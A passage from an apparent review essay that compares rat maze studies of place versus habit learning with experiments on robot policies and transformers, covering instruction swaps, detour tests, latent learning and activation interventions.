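| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 0–1% | 97–100% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% | 30% |

OpenVLA-OFT almost always followed the instruction in the Goal suite and almost never in the Object suite. The table's figures come from versions trained on one suite each, but a single version trained on all four behaved the same way, following the instruction 98 percent of the time in the Goal scene and never in the Object scenes. So a model can use its instructions where the training data made them necessary and ignore them where the layout was enough to identify the task. π0.5 did not ignore them in the Object scenes, but the conflict disrupted it, and it completed neither task in 42 percent of episodes.

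When given gibberish in the Goal scene, the policy acted almost purely out of habit. It carried out one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, instead of stopping or moving at random.

*When Vision Overrides Language* also includes a harder test, with 50 instructions that are feasible in a familiar scene but that the models had seldom or never practiced there. Average success on the instructed task was 0.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, 10 percent for π0 and 13 percent for π0.5. The models completed the scene's old task in 79, 45 and 61 percent of episodes, respectively.

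When the researchers removed the old target in one group of these tasks, average success on the new instruction doubled from 20 to 40 percent, and the gripper touched the correct object in 64 percent of episodes, up from 39 percent. The models could evidently follow some of the new instructions, but the old target had been drawing them away. This may parallel the behavior of Kosaki's rats, whose learned turn became more visible once the pellets lost their appeal. Some of the extra contacts could be accidental, though, because a wandering gripper has fewer wrong objects to touch.

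### Replacing the demonstration

Some policies receive a video instead of a written instruction. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained policies to watch a person do a task and then do it in the robot's own scene, where objects might have been moved or replaced. A policy could score well on familiar tasks without using the video, because the task can often be inferred from the scene. To check for this, the researchers kept the simulated scene but substituted a video of a different task, then counted how often the robot still completed the scene's original task.

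The researchers used five familiar tasks. In one condition, the new video showed a similar task, such as grinding food instead of stirring with a spoon, or putting a cloth in a basket instead of folding a towel. The table gives the average success rates for four policies. ACT and Diffusion Policy are standard imitation methods adapted to take a video as input, and XSkill learns skills common to human and robot videos. π0.5 received a written description of the video.

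| Policy | Correct demonstration | Demonstration of a similar task |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 81% | 31% |
| XSkill | 79% | 31% |
| π0.5 | 73% | 15% |
| Diffusion Policy | 67% | 3% |

When given a video of an unrelated task, such as opening a box, ACT still completed the original task 30 percent of the time, while Diffusion Policy never did.

All four policies therefore depended on the demonstration. The remaining successes of ACT and XSkill suggest that the scene sometimes determined what they did regardless of the video. The results are averages over five tasks, so this may have happened occasionally on all of them or almost always on one or two.

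The drop in success is hard to interpret because the score covers only the original task. Diffusion Policy's score of 3 percent could mean that it attempted the task in the new video, or that the mismatch between video and scene left it unable to do anything useful. The new task would often have been impossible, since a scene set up for hanging a mug may contain nothing to open. Scoring two tasks that are both possible in the same scene would show whether the policies had adopted the new goal or only lost the old one.

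### Obeying can be a second habit

Suppose a rat has learned to turn left when it hears a tone and right when it hears a buzzer. The rat changes direction when the experimenter switches from the tone to the buzzer, but it may just have two habits with different triggers. OpenVLA-OFT's 97 percent in the Goal scene could be explained the same way. The model was trained on all ten tasks with their instructions, so each instruction could act as a cue for its own stored behavior. Following a changed instruction shows that the instruction affects what the policy does, but not that the policy acts to bring about the result the instruction describes.

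Devaluation is stronger evidence than instruction-following because the agent is never trained on the new behavior. Adams and Dickinson's rats had never practiced pressing the lever less for pellets that made them ill. An instruction provides comparable evidence only if it calls for an action that training never paired with it, even though the policy has learned the parts.

Policies have done poorly on tests of this kind. In one LIBERO-PRO example, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told to do both in a single instruction. π0.5 could turn a carrot and push a banana, but it usually failed when Tsagkas and colleagues told it to turn the banana. In the Imitator Game, the best of 15 trained policies succeeded on only 13 percent of simulated attempts at tasks absent from its training. The robot was capable of those tasks, since ACT and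 π0.5 succeeded about 85 percent of the time after ten robot demonstrations of each task.

These failures are consistent with the idea that instructions and videos mainly retrieve practiced behavior, but they don't prove it. A policy could represent a new goal correctly and still lack the skill to reach it. Devaluation tests require less skill, because the animal only has to do less of something or choose another option it already knows.

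A closer robotic counterpart would keep the instruction the same and change only the value of one result. Suppose an arm has learned to pack soup and crackers when told "pack the lunch". In other demonstrations, with different foods, the demonstrator leaves out a food after a remark such as "no rice today". In the test, the arm is told "pack the lunch, no soup today". In the control, which corresponds to the rats' ordinary meal, it is told "pack the lunch, no milk today", where milk was never part of the lunch. If the result matters to the arm, it should leave out only the soup in the test and pack both items in the control. A separate trial would check that it understands the remark, for instance by offering it soup and milk and asking for a drink or a snack with "no soup today".

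Such an arm might still have learned a general habit of avoiding whatever food follows the word "no". The experimenter could make this explanation less likely by giving the news indirectly, for example by saying today's guest can't eat celery when the soup's label lists celery. The arm would then have to connect the guest, the ingredient and the soup before leaving out the soup, which no demonstration would have taught it to do.

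## Blocking the usual route: detour and transfer tests

Suppose the arm does leave out the soup after being told that the guest can't eat celery. It may still have only one way of reaching the crackers. If someone puts a box in that path, the arm may push against the box instead of going around it. An agent can go for the right target on familiar routes and still lack the knowledge to reach it another way.

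A detour test closes the familiar route and leaves open one the agent has never practiced, so the agent can't rely on a stored sequence of movements. A transfer test also checks for knowledge beyond such a sequence, by retraining the agent on a new task and measuring how quickly it learns.

### Eighteen new paths

The best-known detour test is in Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish's *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946). Rats ran across a round table and through a walled alley on the far side, then turned left, right and right again to reach a food box. Each rat made this full run only five times before the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the rest of the route and attached 18 new paths to the table. The paths spread out like the rays of the sun, so psychologists call the apparatus the sunburst maze. Twelve of the paths were six feet long, and the other six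 were shorter because the room was too small.

Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path within six minutes, 19 (36 percent) ran to the end of path 6. Only 9 percent took the two paths closest to the old alley, which a rat should prefer if it has simply learned to run that way. If the rats had chosen at random, with equal chances for each of the 12 long paths, about four would have taken each path, and 19 or more would have taken the same one less than once in a million experiments.

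Tolman and colleagues blocked the alley for a theoretical reason. They argued that if "this rat expects food at that location" means only that a hungry rat will run down the path it was trained on, their theory differs from a stimulus-response theory only in its vocabulary. They therefore redefined the phrase to mean that when the rat's usual path is blocked, it takes the path that points straight to that location.

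The rats took three and a half minutes on average to choose a path. They went back to the blocked alley and tried the first foot or so of several paths before running to the end of one.

### The lamp behind the food

The only light in the room came from a small lamp six inches behind the food box, and it was still there during the test. A rat could have run toward the lamp without knowing where the food had been. Tolman and colleagues replied that the rats used the lamp as a landmark to work out the food's location. They argued that if the lamp had attracted the rats, the paths on either side of path 6 should also have been popular, but only five rats took either of those.

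That reply is also a problem for the map explanation. Paths 5 and 7 led almost to the food, so a rat that knew roughly where the food was should have taken them fairly often. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan made this point in 1947, according to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022). They also repeated the experiment in the same maze, but with all 18 paths long, and no rat took path 6. The table compares this result with two later ones from Kim's review. In 1948 Gentry's group used a harder training maze with eight choice points, and in 2018 Wilson and Wilson tested people in a virtual copy of the sunburst maze.

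| Experiment | Took the path toward the goal | Took the two paths closest to the old route |
|---|---|---|
| Rats, 1946 | 36% | 9% |
| Rats, 1947 | 0% | 37.5% |
| Rats, 1947, with nine more training runs | 0% | 30% |
| Rats, 1948, harder training maze | 5% | 52.5% |
| People, 2018, evenly lit room | 5% | 35% |

Tolman's group had suggested that more training would have sent more rats down path 6, but the nine extra runs did not have that effect. In 1958, Birch and Korn kept the short paths short, as in the original, and also failed to reproduce the result. Seven of their 12 rats made a final choice, and none of the seven chose path 5, 6 or 7.

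The evidence about the lamp is mixed. With a lamp at the goal, 20 percent of Wilson and Wilson's participants took path 6, compared with 5 percent in even light, but those percentages represent only four people and one person. Gentry's rats still preferred the paths near the old alley when the experimenters moved the lamp or made it brighter. Birch and Korn's rats did follow a moved lamp, but only after 20 extra runs.

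Turning habits offer another explanation. The original route had one left turn and two right turns, and path 6 lay to the right. In 1967 Young and colleagues trained rats in an enclosed maze with no view of the room, and the rats favored the paths on the right. Rats trained on a route with equal numbers of left and right turns had no such preference. Tolman could have objected that a rat in an enclosed maze has little to learn from except its own turns.

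Kim concludes that training in this maze more likely taught rats a response than a place. Nobody has explained why so many of the 1946 rats chose path 6, and it probably wasn't chance. Still, several laboratories could not repeat the result, so it is weak evidence for a map. Other animals may do better, and Kim cites a 2020 report of bats flying home by new, straight routes.

### Taxi rides with forced turns

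Researchers can run a similar test on a network that gives driving directions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi ride as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The training loss is the same as in behavior cloning, with recorded routes as the demonstrations.

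The researchers trained separate networks on three kinds of route between real pickup and dropoff points: the shortest routes, routes that were shortest after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and routes that wandered at random. All the networks gave legal directions to the destination for 96 to 99 percent of new pairs of points. Of the routes given by the network trained on shortest routes, 97 percent were the shortest possible.

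The researchers then added detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's direction with a random legal one, and they made sure the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of rides that stayed legal and reached the destination.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
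| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A ride in the shortest-route data is about 40 steps long, so a 1 percent chance of a detour at each step puts at least one detour into roughly a third of rides. Almost a third of rides failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail.

The network trained on random routes was much larger than the one trained on shortest routes, but size doesn't explain the difference in their results. The network trained on routes with traffic was just as large, with 1.5 billion parameters, and did worst. Random routes cross intersections in many directions and on the way to many places, whereas shortest routes never include a recovery from a wrong turn.

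The failures may have another explanation. The shortest-route network's training data contained no rides that went the wrong way, so it may have had a good map and failed because the history was unfamiliar. Vafa and colleagues ran a second test that helps check this. They took two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, using only routes in which the network gave every turn a probability above 1 percent. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a correct map would treat them alike and score 1. The shortest-route network scored 0.10, and even the random-route network scored only 0.50. Unfamiliar histories are therefore unlikely to explain all the failures.

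Yet a simple classifier could identify the taxi's current intersection from the networks' internal activity more than 90 percent of the time. The networks carried this information, but the directions they gave did not consistently depend on it.

These networks were small and had learned only from taxi routes. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) later trained similar networks for longer, making six passes through the random routes. With a 75 percent chance of a detour at each turn, an ordinary transformer completed 85 percent of rides. Training the network to predict several turns at once raised this to 95 percent, as did training it to predict its own next internal state.

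Longer training did much less for networks that saw only shortest routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks for 30 passes through those routes. With a 1 percent chance of a detour, the ordinary transformer completed only 69 percent of rides, and their best new method reached 73 percent. On this evidence, the variety of the routes matters more than how long the network trains on them.

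### Blocked aisles and moved gaps

Robots that learn to navigate from recordings can also pick up a shortcut strategy that fails when a route closes. In *InfraVLA* (2026), a robot drives through aisles that may be blocked out of its own camera's view, and fixed surveillance cameras show which aisles are open. After the first stage of training, the robot took the same aisles as a shortest-path algorithm in only 44 percent of runs.

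To find the reason, the researchers ran a kind of swap test, giving the policy the robot's own image from one run and the surveillance images from another. Its predictions matched the direction the robot was already facing, whatever the surveillance images showed. In training, a slight turn of the robot had been enough to predict the route. The researchers broke this link between heading and route by adding six recordings in which noise disturbed the robot's heading. The robot then reached every goal and took the shortest route in 92 percent of runs.

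The same approach worked for two patterns of blocked aisles that the researchers had kept out of training, so the policy had not just memorized a route for each pattern. But surveillance cameras showed it which aisles were open when it chose a route. A robot without those images would have to remember how the aisles connect, as the rats did.

A robot can also get past an obstacle by searching. *Ergodic Imitation for Adaptive Exploration around Demonstrations* (2026) describes a simulated agent that follows a demonstrated path through narrow gaps in walls. When the researchers moved the gaps, a wall blocked the path. The agent detected that it was making no progress and explored more and more widely around the demonstration until it got through. It had up to 1,000 steps to reach the goal, so it could do this without knowing where the new gap was. To separate knowledge from search, an experimenter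 should record the agent's first committed choice and compare its route with a random searcher's.

### Knowledge that doesn't show

An agent can also know more than its behavior shows. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats once a day through a maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found none until the eleventh day.

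For ten days the third group kept entering blind alleys and seemed to be learning little. Once there was food, its errors dropped abruptly. If learning had begun with the first meal, the errors should have fallen as gradually as they did in the rats that were fed from the start. The rats had evidently learned much of the layout already, but had no reason to hurry through it until there was food. Blodgett had found the same effect a year earlier and called it latent learning.

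Leaving the maze may itself have been a mild reward for the unfed rats. An experiment by Spence and Lippitt makes this explanation less likely. They used a Y-shaped maze with food on the left and water on the right, and rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty. After every run, the rat went back to a cage with other rats, whichever arm it had entered. When the experimenters later made some rats hungry and others thirsty, the hungry ones mostly went left and the thirsty ones mostly went right on their first run. The return to the cage had rewarded both arms equally, so it can't explain why the two groups mostly chose different arms.

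Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, built a version for behavior-cloned agents. Each of 100 simulated mazes contained 20 objects. In the demonstrations, 15 objects were goals, and the agent often passed the other five on the way. In the test, the agent had to go to one of those five.

The agents did much worse with these objects than with the practiced goals. Both tests used new starting points, so navigating from a new start was not the main difficulty. Some successes may have come from wandering until the object appeared. Another set of agents could consult recordings of relevant past episodes, both in training and in the test. They found the five objects significantly more often, though still far less reliably than the practiced goals. The recordings contained useful information about the objects that agents with ordinary training could not use for a new goal.

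This was a harder test than Spence and Lippitt's, because their rats had visited both ends of the maze. But it shows a risk specific to cloning. The demonstrator's actions depend on the current goal, so training an agent to match them does little to make it remember how to reach anything else.

### Learning speed as a measure

Tolman and Honzik's rats showed what they had already learned by how fast they improved, and networks can be tested the same way. An experimenter chooses a new task that would be easy to learn if the network had learned one rule and hard if it had learned another. The experimenter then retrains a copy of the network on that task, counts how many demonstrations it needs, and compares this with the number needed by a network without the original training.

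Suppose a gripper has learned to fetch a bottle that always stood on the left of the table. An object rule should help it learn to fetch the bottle from anywhere, while a place rule should help it learn to pick up whatever stands on the left. The invented numbers below show how many demonstrations each network needs to reach 90 percent success.

| Network (invented numbers) | Bottle, anywhere | Anything, on the left |
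|---|---|---|
| Untrained control | 200 | 200 |
| Skill control | 120 | 120 |
| Network A | 40 | 110 |
| Network B | 150 | 30 |

The skill control has practiced reaching and gripping with the same arm, but with other objects in other positions. If $N$ is the number of demonstrations needed, the saving from earlier training is

$$S = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{trained}}}{N_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Network A had mainly learned about the bottle. It saves 80 percent on the bottle task and 45 percent on the other, but the skill control saves 40 percent on both just from having learned to move the arm. Very little of A's 45 percent therefore has to do with the left of the table.

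Network B saves 85 percent on the place task and 25 percent on the bottle task. It learns the bottle task faster than the untrained network but more slowly than the skill control, so its habit of going left seems to slow its learning. Comparing it only with the untrained network would not have shown this.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a related method, retraining networks on small amounts of data from new tasks and examining what they predicted for the rest of each task, rather than how fast they learned. One transformer had learned to predict the orbits of planets almost perfectly. When the researchers retrained it to predict the force on each planet, its predictions were poor, and formulas fitted to them gave a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. A comparison model given the planets' true masses, positions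 and velocities recovered Newton's law, which showed that the task was possible.

They also tested networks trained on the board game Othello. In each new task, every board position had an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A network that represents games by their board positions should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71, so training gave no advantage on this measure. On the much simpler problem of tracking a position on a line of five squares, training raised the transformer's score from 0.27 to 0.48.

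When researchers retrained an Othello network to reproduce the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept track of only the parts of the board it needed to predict moves.

Fast learning shows that a network has knowledge useful for the new task, but not that this knowledge guided its original behavior. A gripper's network may contain information about both the bottle and its usual place, and so learn both new tasks from fewer demonstrations, even if only the bottle or only the place determines where the gripper reaches. A probe without retraining is still the better test of which one does.

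### Why a detour can fail

Suppose a gripper stops in front of a box that blocks its usual reach to the bottle. The policy may not have learned another route. It may have learned where to go but be unable to make the curved movement. Or the box may make the camera image so unfamiliar that the policy fails altogether. The usual three-outcome scoring helps, but the last two explanations each need a control.

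To control for the unfamiliar movement, the experimenter can start the hand partway along the new route, or ask for a practiced object that requires the same curve. To control for the changed image, the experimenter can place the same box beside the usual route, where it takes up as much of the picture without blocking anything. The sunburst experiment had no such control. Its rats met a blocked alley and 18 new paths at once, so those that chose badly may have been confused.

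A lack of skill can look like good memory. *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation* (2026) tested walking robots that have no camera and discover a blocked branch by bumping into it. The robots then had to return to the junction and take the other branch. A controller that could walk toward a goal but had no route memory re-entered the blocked branch in only 7 percent of trials, while one with a short memory did so in 56 percent. The first controller's figure was low because it rarely got back to the junction, and it took the open branch in only 8 percent of trials. The controller with a lasting route memory took the open branch every time.

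An agent may also fail because it doesn't know that the route has closed. *UrbanGround* (2026), a set of navigation tests in a simulated city, announces a road closure partway through the journey and marks it on the agent's map. This makes the test easier to interpret, but it then measures whether the agent can plan a new route with a map in front of it, whereas Tolman's rats had to remember where the food was.

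A successful detour also needs checking, because if the bottle is visible above the box, the gripper can steer toward it the whole way, as a rat might have steered toward the lamp. Hiding the bottle behind a screen once the trial begins would prevent this, but the policy would then need a record of its earlier observations. A control trial with the screen in place and the usual route open would show whether the policy can use such a record.

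## Switching parts off: what is learned but not shown

A behavioral probe shows which rule controls the agent's behavior, but not what else the agent has learned. A gripper that follows the bottle to a new position may also have learned to go to the bottle's old spot, but it can't go to both places at once.

Experimenters can find out more about what a rat has learned by temporarily silencing one part of its brain just before the probe and seeing which rule the rat then follows.

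### Silencing the hippocampus or the caudate

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, trained rats on the dual-solution task in a cross-shaped maze. Each rat ran four times a day for a week, then had a probe starting from the opposite arm on day 8. After another week of training, it had a second probe on day 16.

Three minutes before each probe, the researchers injected either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, a brain region that other research has linked to habits. Some rats received lidocaine, an anesthetic that temporarily stops the tissue from working, and others received saline. All training took place without the drug, so lidocaine could change how the rats used what they had learned but not what they learned.

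| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | went to the old place | repeated the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | no preference | repeated the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate | went to the old place | went to the old place |

The entries describe what each group tended to do. On day 8, the rats with a silenced hippocampus had no preference. They may have been unable to use what they knew about the place, or the drug may have confused them. But on day 16, rats given the same treatment consistently made the old turn. So it's more likely that the rats on day 8 couldn't use what they knew about the place, and that the turn wasn't yet strong enough to take over.

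The most important result is in the bottom right of the table. On day 16, rats with a silenced caudate went back to the food's location. They can't have learned it in the three minutes after the injection, so they must have remembered it throughout the second week, while rats with working brains were coming to rely on the turn. An experimenter who saw only the saline group would have wrongly concluded that a turning habit had replaced their memory of the location. In an encyclopedia article, *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard describes the place memory as "un-masked".

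As with any probe from the opposite arm, the rats that seemed to return to a place may have been running in the old compass direction. In that case the hippocampus was supporting a direction rule, but the rats would still have kept a second rule that their behavior on day 16 didn't show.

### Strengthening one rule after training

In a 1999 experiment, Packard tried to change how strongly rats learned each rule. He used the same kind of maze and the same two probe days, but after early training sessions he injected the rats with glutamate, a chemical neurons use to signal to one another. Because the injections came after the runs, they couldn't have helped a rat find the food that day, but they presumably strengthened its memory of what it had just done.

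Rats given saline went to the old place on day 8 and repeated the turn on day 16, as before. Rats given glutamate in the hippocampus mostly went to the old place on both days, and rats given it in the caudate mostly repeated the turn on both days. All the rats had practiced the same task, so neither the task nor the number of runs determined which rule they followed.

The shift from place to turn does not always happen either. Goodman reports that Gardner and colleagues (2013) blocked it by giving rats a separate memory problem throughout training. Some studies have found the shift only in males, while females' preferences depended on their estrogen levels. Others have found no consistent preference in females.

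### Why two regions are better than one

Packard and McGaugh found that silencing the hippocampus stopped rats from going to the old place but not from repeating a turn, whereas silencing the caudate disrupted the turn but not going to the place. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation: one intervention disrupts behavior X but not Y, and another disrupts Y but not X. The hippocampus result alone could mean that going to a place is the more delicate ability, which fails first after any disturbance to the brain. The caudate result makes this explanation unlikely, because rats that lost the turn could still go to the place.

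The two halves of the pattern come from different days. Rats with no part of the brain switched off mostly went to the place on day 8 and mostly repeated the turn on day 16, so each day's test had only one preference to disrupt. The comparison within each day is still fair, because both groups had the same amount of training and the same drug.

The experiment had two other features that a similar test on a network would need. First, saline injections controlled for the injection itself, and lidocaine in the other region controlled for the general effect of inactivating brain tissue. Second, the rats could still run the maze. If they had been unable to, the test could not have shown whether they retained either rule.

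### From lidocaine to activations

The simplest way to do this to a network is to remove one of its inputs, as Fei and colleagues did when they blacked out one of the robot's cameras. A more selective method changes the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next.

Setting activations to zero is the closest equivalent of lidocaine, but it can easily disable the whole policy. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) zeroed single layers of X-VLA, a vision-language-action model with about a billion parameters. The model failed every LIBERO task no matter which of its 24 layers they zeroed. Because the failure was total, it reveals little about the rules X-VLA had learned.

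Silencing too little is also a problem. When Grant and colleagues removed single features (patterns of activity they had linked to a concept such as "bowl" or "open"), 92 percent of the removals had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT's success. The network may store the same information in several places. So if an experimenter silences one part and the old rule doesn't appear, that is weak evidence that the network lacks the rule.

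A third method, activation patching, replaces activations with ones from another run. The experimenter runs the network on an original input and saves its activations, then runs it on an altered input, such as a changed instruction. Finally, the experimenter repeats the altered run but restores the saved activations at one layer, $\ell$. The effect of that layer is

$$E(\ell) = M(\text{altered input, layer } \ell \text{ restored}) - M(\text{altered input})$$

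where $M$ is some measure of the output, such as its distance from the demonstrator's action. If restoring a layer brings the output much closer to the demonstrator's action, that layer carries information that the alteration had spoiled.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used this method on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, another vision-language-action model. They tested both models on 10,000 moments sampled from LIBERO demonstrations. The models reacted strongly when the researchers deleted the instruction or reversed a direction in it, such as by changing "left" to "right". They reacted much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. This fits the earlier evidence that models often identify the target from the layout. But the researchers compared predicted actions with recorded ones and did not let the robot finish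 the task, so the results don't show where the arm would have gone.

The same study found that reversing a direction in GR00T had some of the largest effects on the action but changed the overall pattern of activations comparatively little. An experimenter who looks only for large internal changes could therefore miss ones that strongly affect the action.

### Redirecting a simulated mouse

An early intervention of this kind used a network trained by reward rather than imitation. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) studied a simulated mouse trained in mazes with cheese near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the mouse went by editing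 those channels.

This is a fairly direct example of one network with two rules, where the situation affects which one appears in the mouse's behavior. It falls short of a double dissociation, which would also require an edit that stopped the mouse going to the corner but left its pursuit of cheese intact.

Researchers have since made similar edits to robot policies. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a physical arm without retraining either. Their edits changed things such as how fast the arm moved and how high it lifted. Grant and colleagues point out that such edits don't change the task, so they can't show whether the policy is pursuing an object or heading for a location.

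### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues tried to separate those possibilities with a much larger intervention. π0.5 has one part that reads the camera images and the instruction, and another, the action expert, that generates the movements. The researchers recorded the activity of the expert's last two layers while the model did one simulated task. They then gave the model a different task in a different scene and replaced the activity of those layers with the recording at every step.

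In 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes, the arm's actions resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the task in front of it. Its success rate on the current task fell to 2.6 percent. As a control, the researchers overwrote the same layers with random activity of equal size. In 200 such episodes, the arm's actions were closer to those of the recorded task 45.5 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. So the effect depended on what was in the recording, not just on disrupting those layers.

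They repeated the experiment on a physical arm with two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking one block on another.

| Activity in the last two layers | Told to move the toy: stacked the blocks | Told to stack the blocks: moved the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Unchanged | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, equal size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight trials where the recording didn't lead to the toy task, the arm still reached for the toy first but failed to grip it.

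The researchers then took the object used in the recorded task and moved it 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position. It closed on air if nothing was there and picked up the wrong block if another one was. Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn motor programs tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why the policies fail when objects move.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion very well. π0.5 generates each set of actions by starting from random noise and refining it into movements. In simulation, when the researchers reused the original noise along with the recorded activity, the model's output matched the recorded actions exactly. They also reused the noise on the physical arm, so overwriting the last two layers there was close to playing back the recorded commands, and commands recorded for one position will miss an object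 that has moved. If someone could stimulate a rat's muscles in the sequence recorded on an earlier run, then whatever the rat had learned, it would also end up at the old food location.

One of the researchers' controls supports this. When they left the activations unchanged and gave the ordinary instruction, the arm reached the moved object. So the policy was using visual input, at least for shifts of this size, and the intervention had blocked that input.

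Testing with more varied training data could help settle the question. If the policy has learned programs tied to coordinates, Grant and colleagues expect the recording to override the scene less often as the data becomes more varied. If the method amounts to playback, variety should make little difference. So far they have tested only the amount of data. The recording overrode the scene in all 54 episodes, whether they used all the demonstrations or a tenth of them.

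The results for other models also depend heavily on the scoring. For X-VLA, the recorded task won in 99.8 percent of cases when the researchers excluded near-ties, but in only 39.5 percent when they included them.

### Restoring a goal without an instruction

A less publicized experiment in the same paper is more informative because it leaves the robot to work out its own movements. In scenes where several tasks were possible, the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then edited the activations in the part of the model that reads the instruction, adding the difference between its usual response to the real instruction and its response to the filler. They left the camera images and the action expert unchanged.

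The table shows how often each model completed the chosen task. For π0.5, the edit added the same pattern at every word position in one early layer, while the edits to the other models varied by position.

| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| Filler | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Filler, edited toward the task | 75% | 52% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
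| Filler, random edit of equal size | 4% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Filler, edited toward another task | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In four of the five models, the edit restored much or all of the lost performance. Random edits and edits toward other tasks did not, so the recovery depended on the content of the edit and not just on disturbing the model. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images and words together in one network, so it had no separate instruction pathway to edit.

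The researchers tried two other layers in π0.5 without success before finding layers that worked. Choosing a layer by its results tends to exaggerate the effect, but this can hardly explain a gap between 75 and 4 percent.

The edit, like an ordinary instruction, could give the robot either a goal or a cue for a practiced reach. The edits came from successful runs in the same scene, where a goal and a cue would lead to the same behavior. A swap test on the edited robot would at least show whether it follows the object or returns to the old position.

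Grant and colleagues also don't show a double dissociation between rules. Their closest result comes from SmolVLA, a small model with separate pathways for understanding and movement. Overwriting the movement pathway tended to make the arm reach for the wrong location, while overwriting the understanding pathway tended to make it stall. This suggests that the pathways do different jobs, but stalling doesn't show that the model learned a second rule.

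### When a hidden rule might matter

A policy that passes a swap test may still have the habit of going to the old spot, just as Packard and McGaugh's rats kept their memory of the old place. Nobody would notice in ordinary use, but if the camera lens got dirty and the bottle became hard to see, the robot might go to the old spot. Further training might also strengthen the habit, for instance if a factory fine-tuned the robot on a few hundred recordings in which the bottle never moved.

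The evidence that a learned rule can persist without showing in behavior is direct for rats but much less complete for networks. The maze-solving mouse switched between going to the cheese and going to the corner, and removing the old target helped some robot arms follow new instructions. Grant and colleagues also describe work by Li (2026), who blended π0's internal states for two instructions and got the robot to chain the two behaviors into a new task.

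Like the networks that gave taxi directions, robot policies can carry information without consistently acting on it. Grant and colleagues could tell from the late layers of each language-capable model, with over 99 percent accuracy, which kind of instruction it had received. Yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. A rival rule would have to be able to control the arm, so unused information alone doesn't count as one. None of these experiments showed that an imitation-trained policy still had its old habit after passing a swap test, or that further training brought the habit back.

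An experimenter could easily test this by training a gripper with the bottle always on the left, then continuing with the bottle in random positions until the gripper passed the swap test. The experimenter would then place the bottle on the right and gradually weaken the network's information about it, by blending the activations for that part of the image with those from a picture of the bare table. If the gripper began reaching to the left, the old rule of reaching left would have survived. If its reaches scattered, the old rule would probably have gone or become too weak to guide a reach.

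The experiment would need a second network trained on random positions from the start, in case reaching left is easier for the arm. It would also need an edit of equal size to an irrelevant part of the image, and a few trials with another object to confirm that the arm could still fetch things. A double dissociation would also require an edit that stopped the arm from going to the old spot but left it able to follow the bottle.

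## What decides which rule is learned, and how to change it

Packard changed which rule rats followed by injecting glutamate into one brain region or another. Hiding the room from the rats with curtains can have much the same effect. Rats usually learned to go to a place faster than they learned to make a turn when the room had plenty to look at, and learned the turn faster when the room was bare. As these results accumulated in the 1950s, it made less and less sense to ask which kind of learning was natural to rats.

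Restle (1957), in *Discrimination of cues in mazes*, argued that "a rat in a maze will use all relevant cues" and that the influence of each kind of cue depends on how much of it there is and how well the animal can sense it. He thought that further attempts to prove that rats are by nature place learners or response learners would be fruitless. Goodman reports that few researchers published such attempts in the following decade.

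### Counting cues

Restle based this on a mathematical model, which Trabasso (1959), in *A Test of the Hypothesis of Additivity-of-Cues in a Two-Choice Discrimination Learning*, sets out in a thesis that Restle supervised. A cue is anything in the situation that the animal can learn to respond to. It is relevant if it predicts where the food is, and irrelevant if it doesn't. On each run, a fixed fraction $\theta$ of the relevant cues that don't yet point to the correct choice come to do so. The same fraction of the irrelevant cues drop out, meaning that the rat stops taking them into account. Restle assumed that this fraction equals the relevant share of all the cues:

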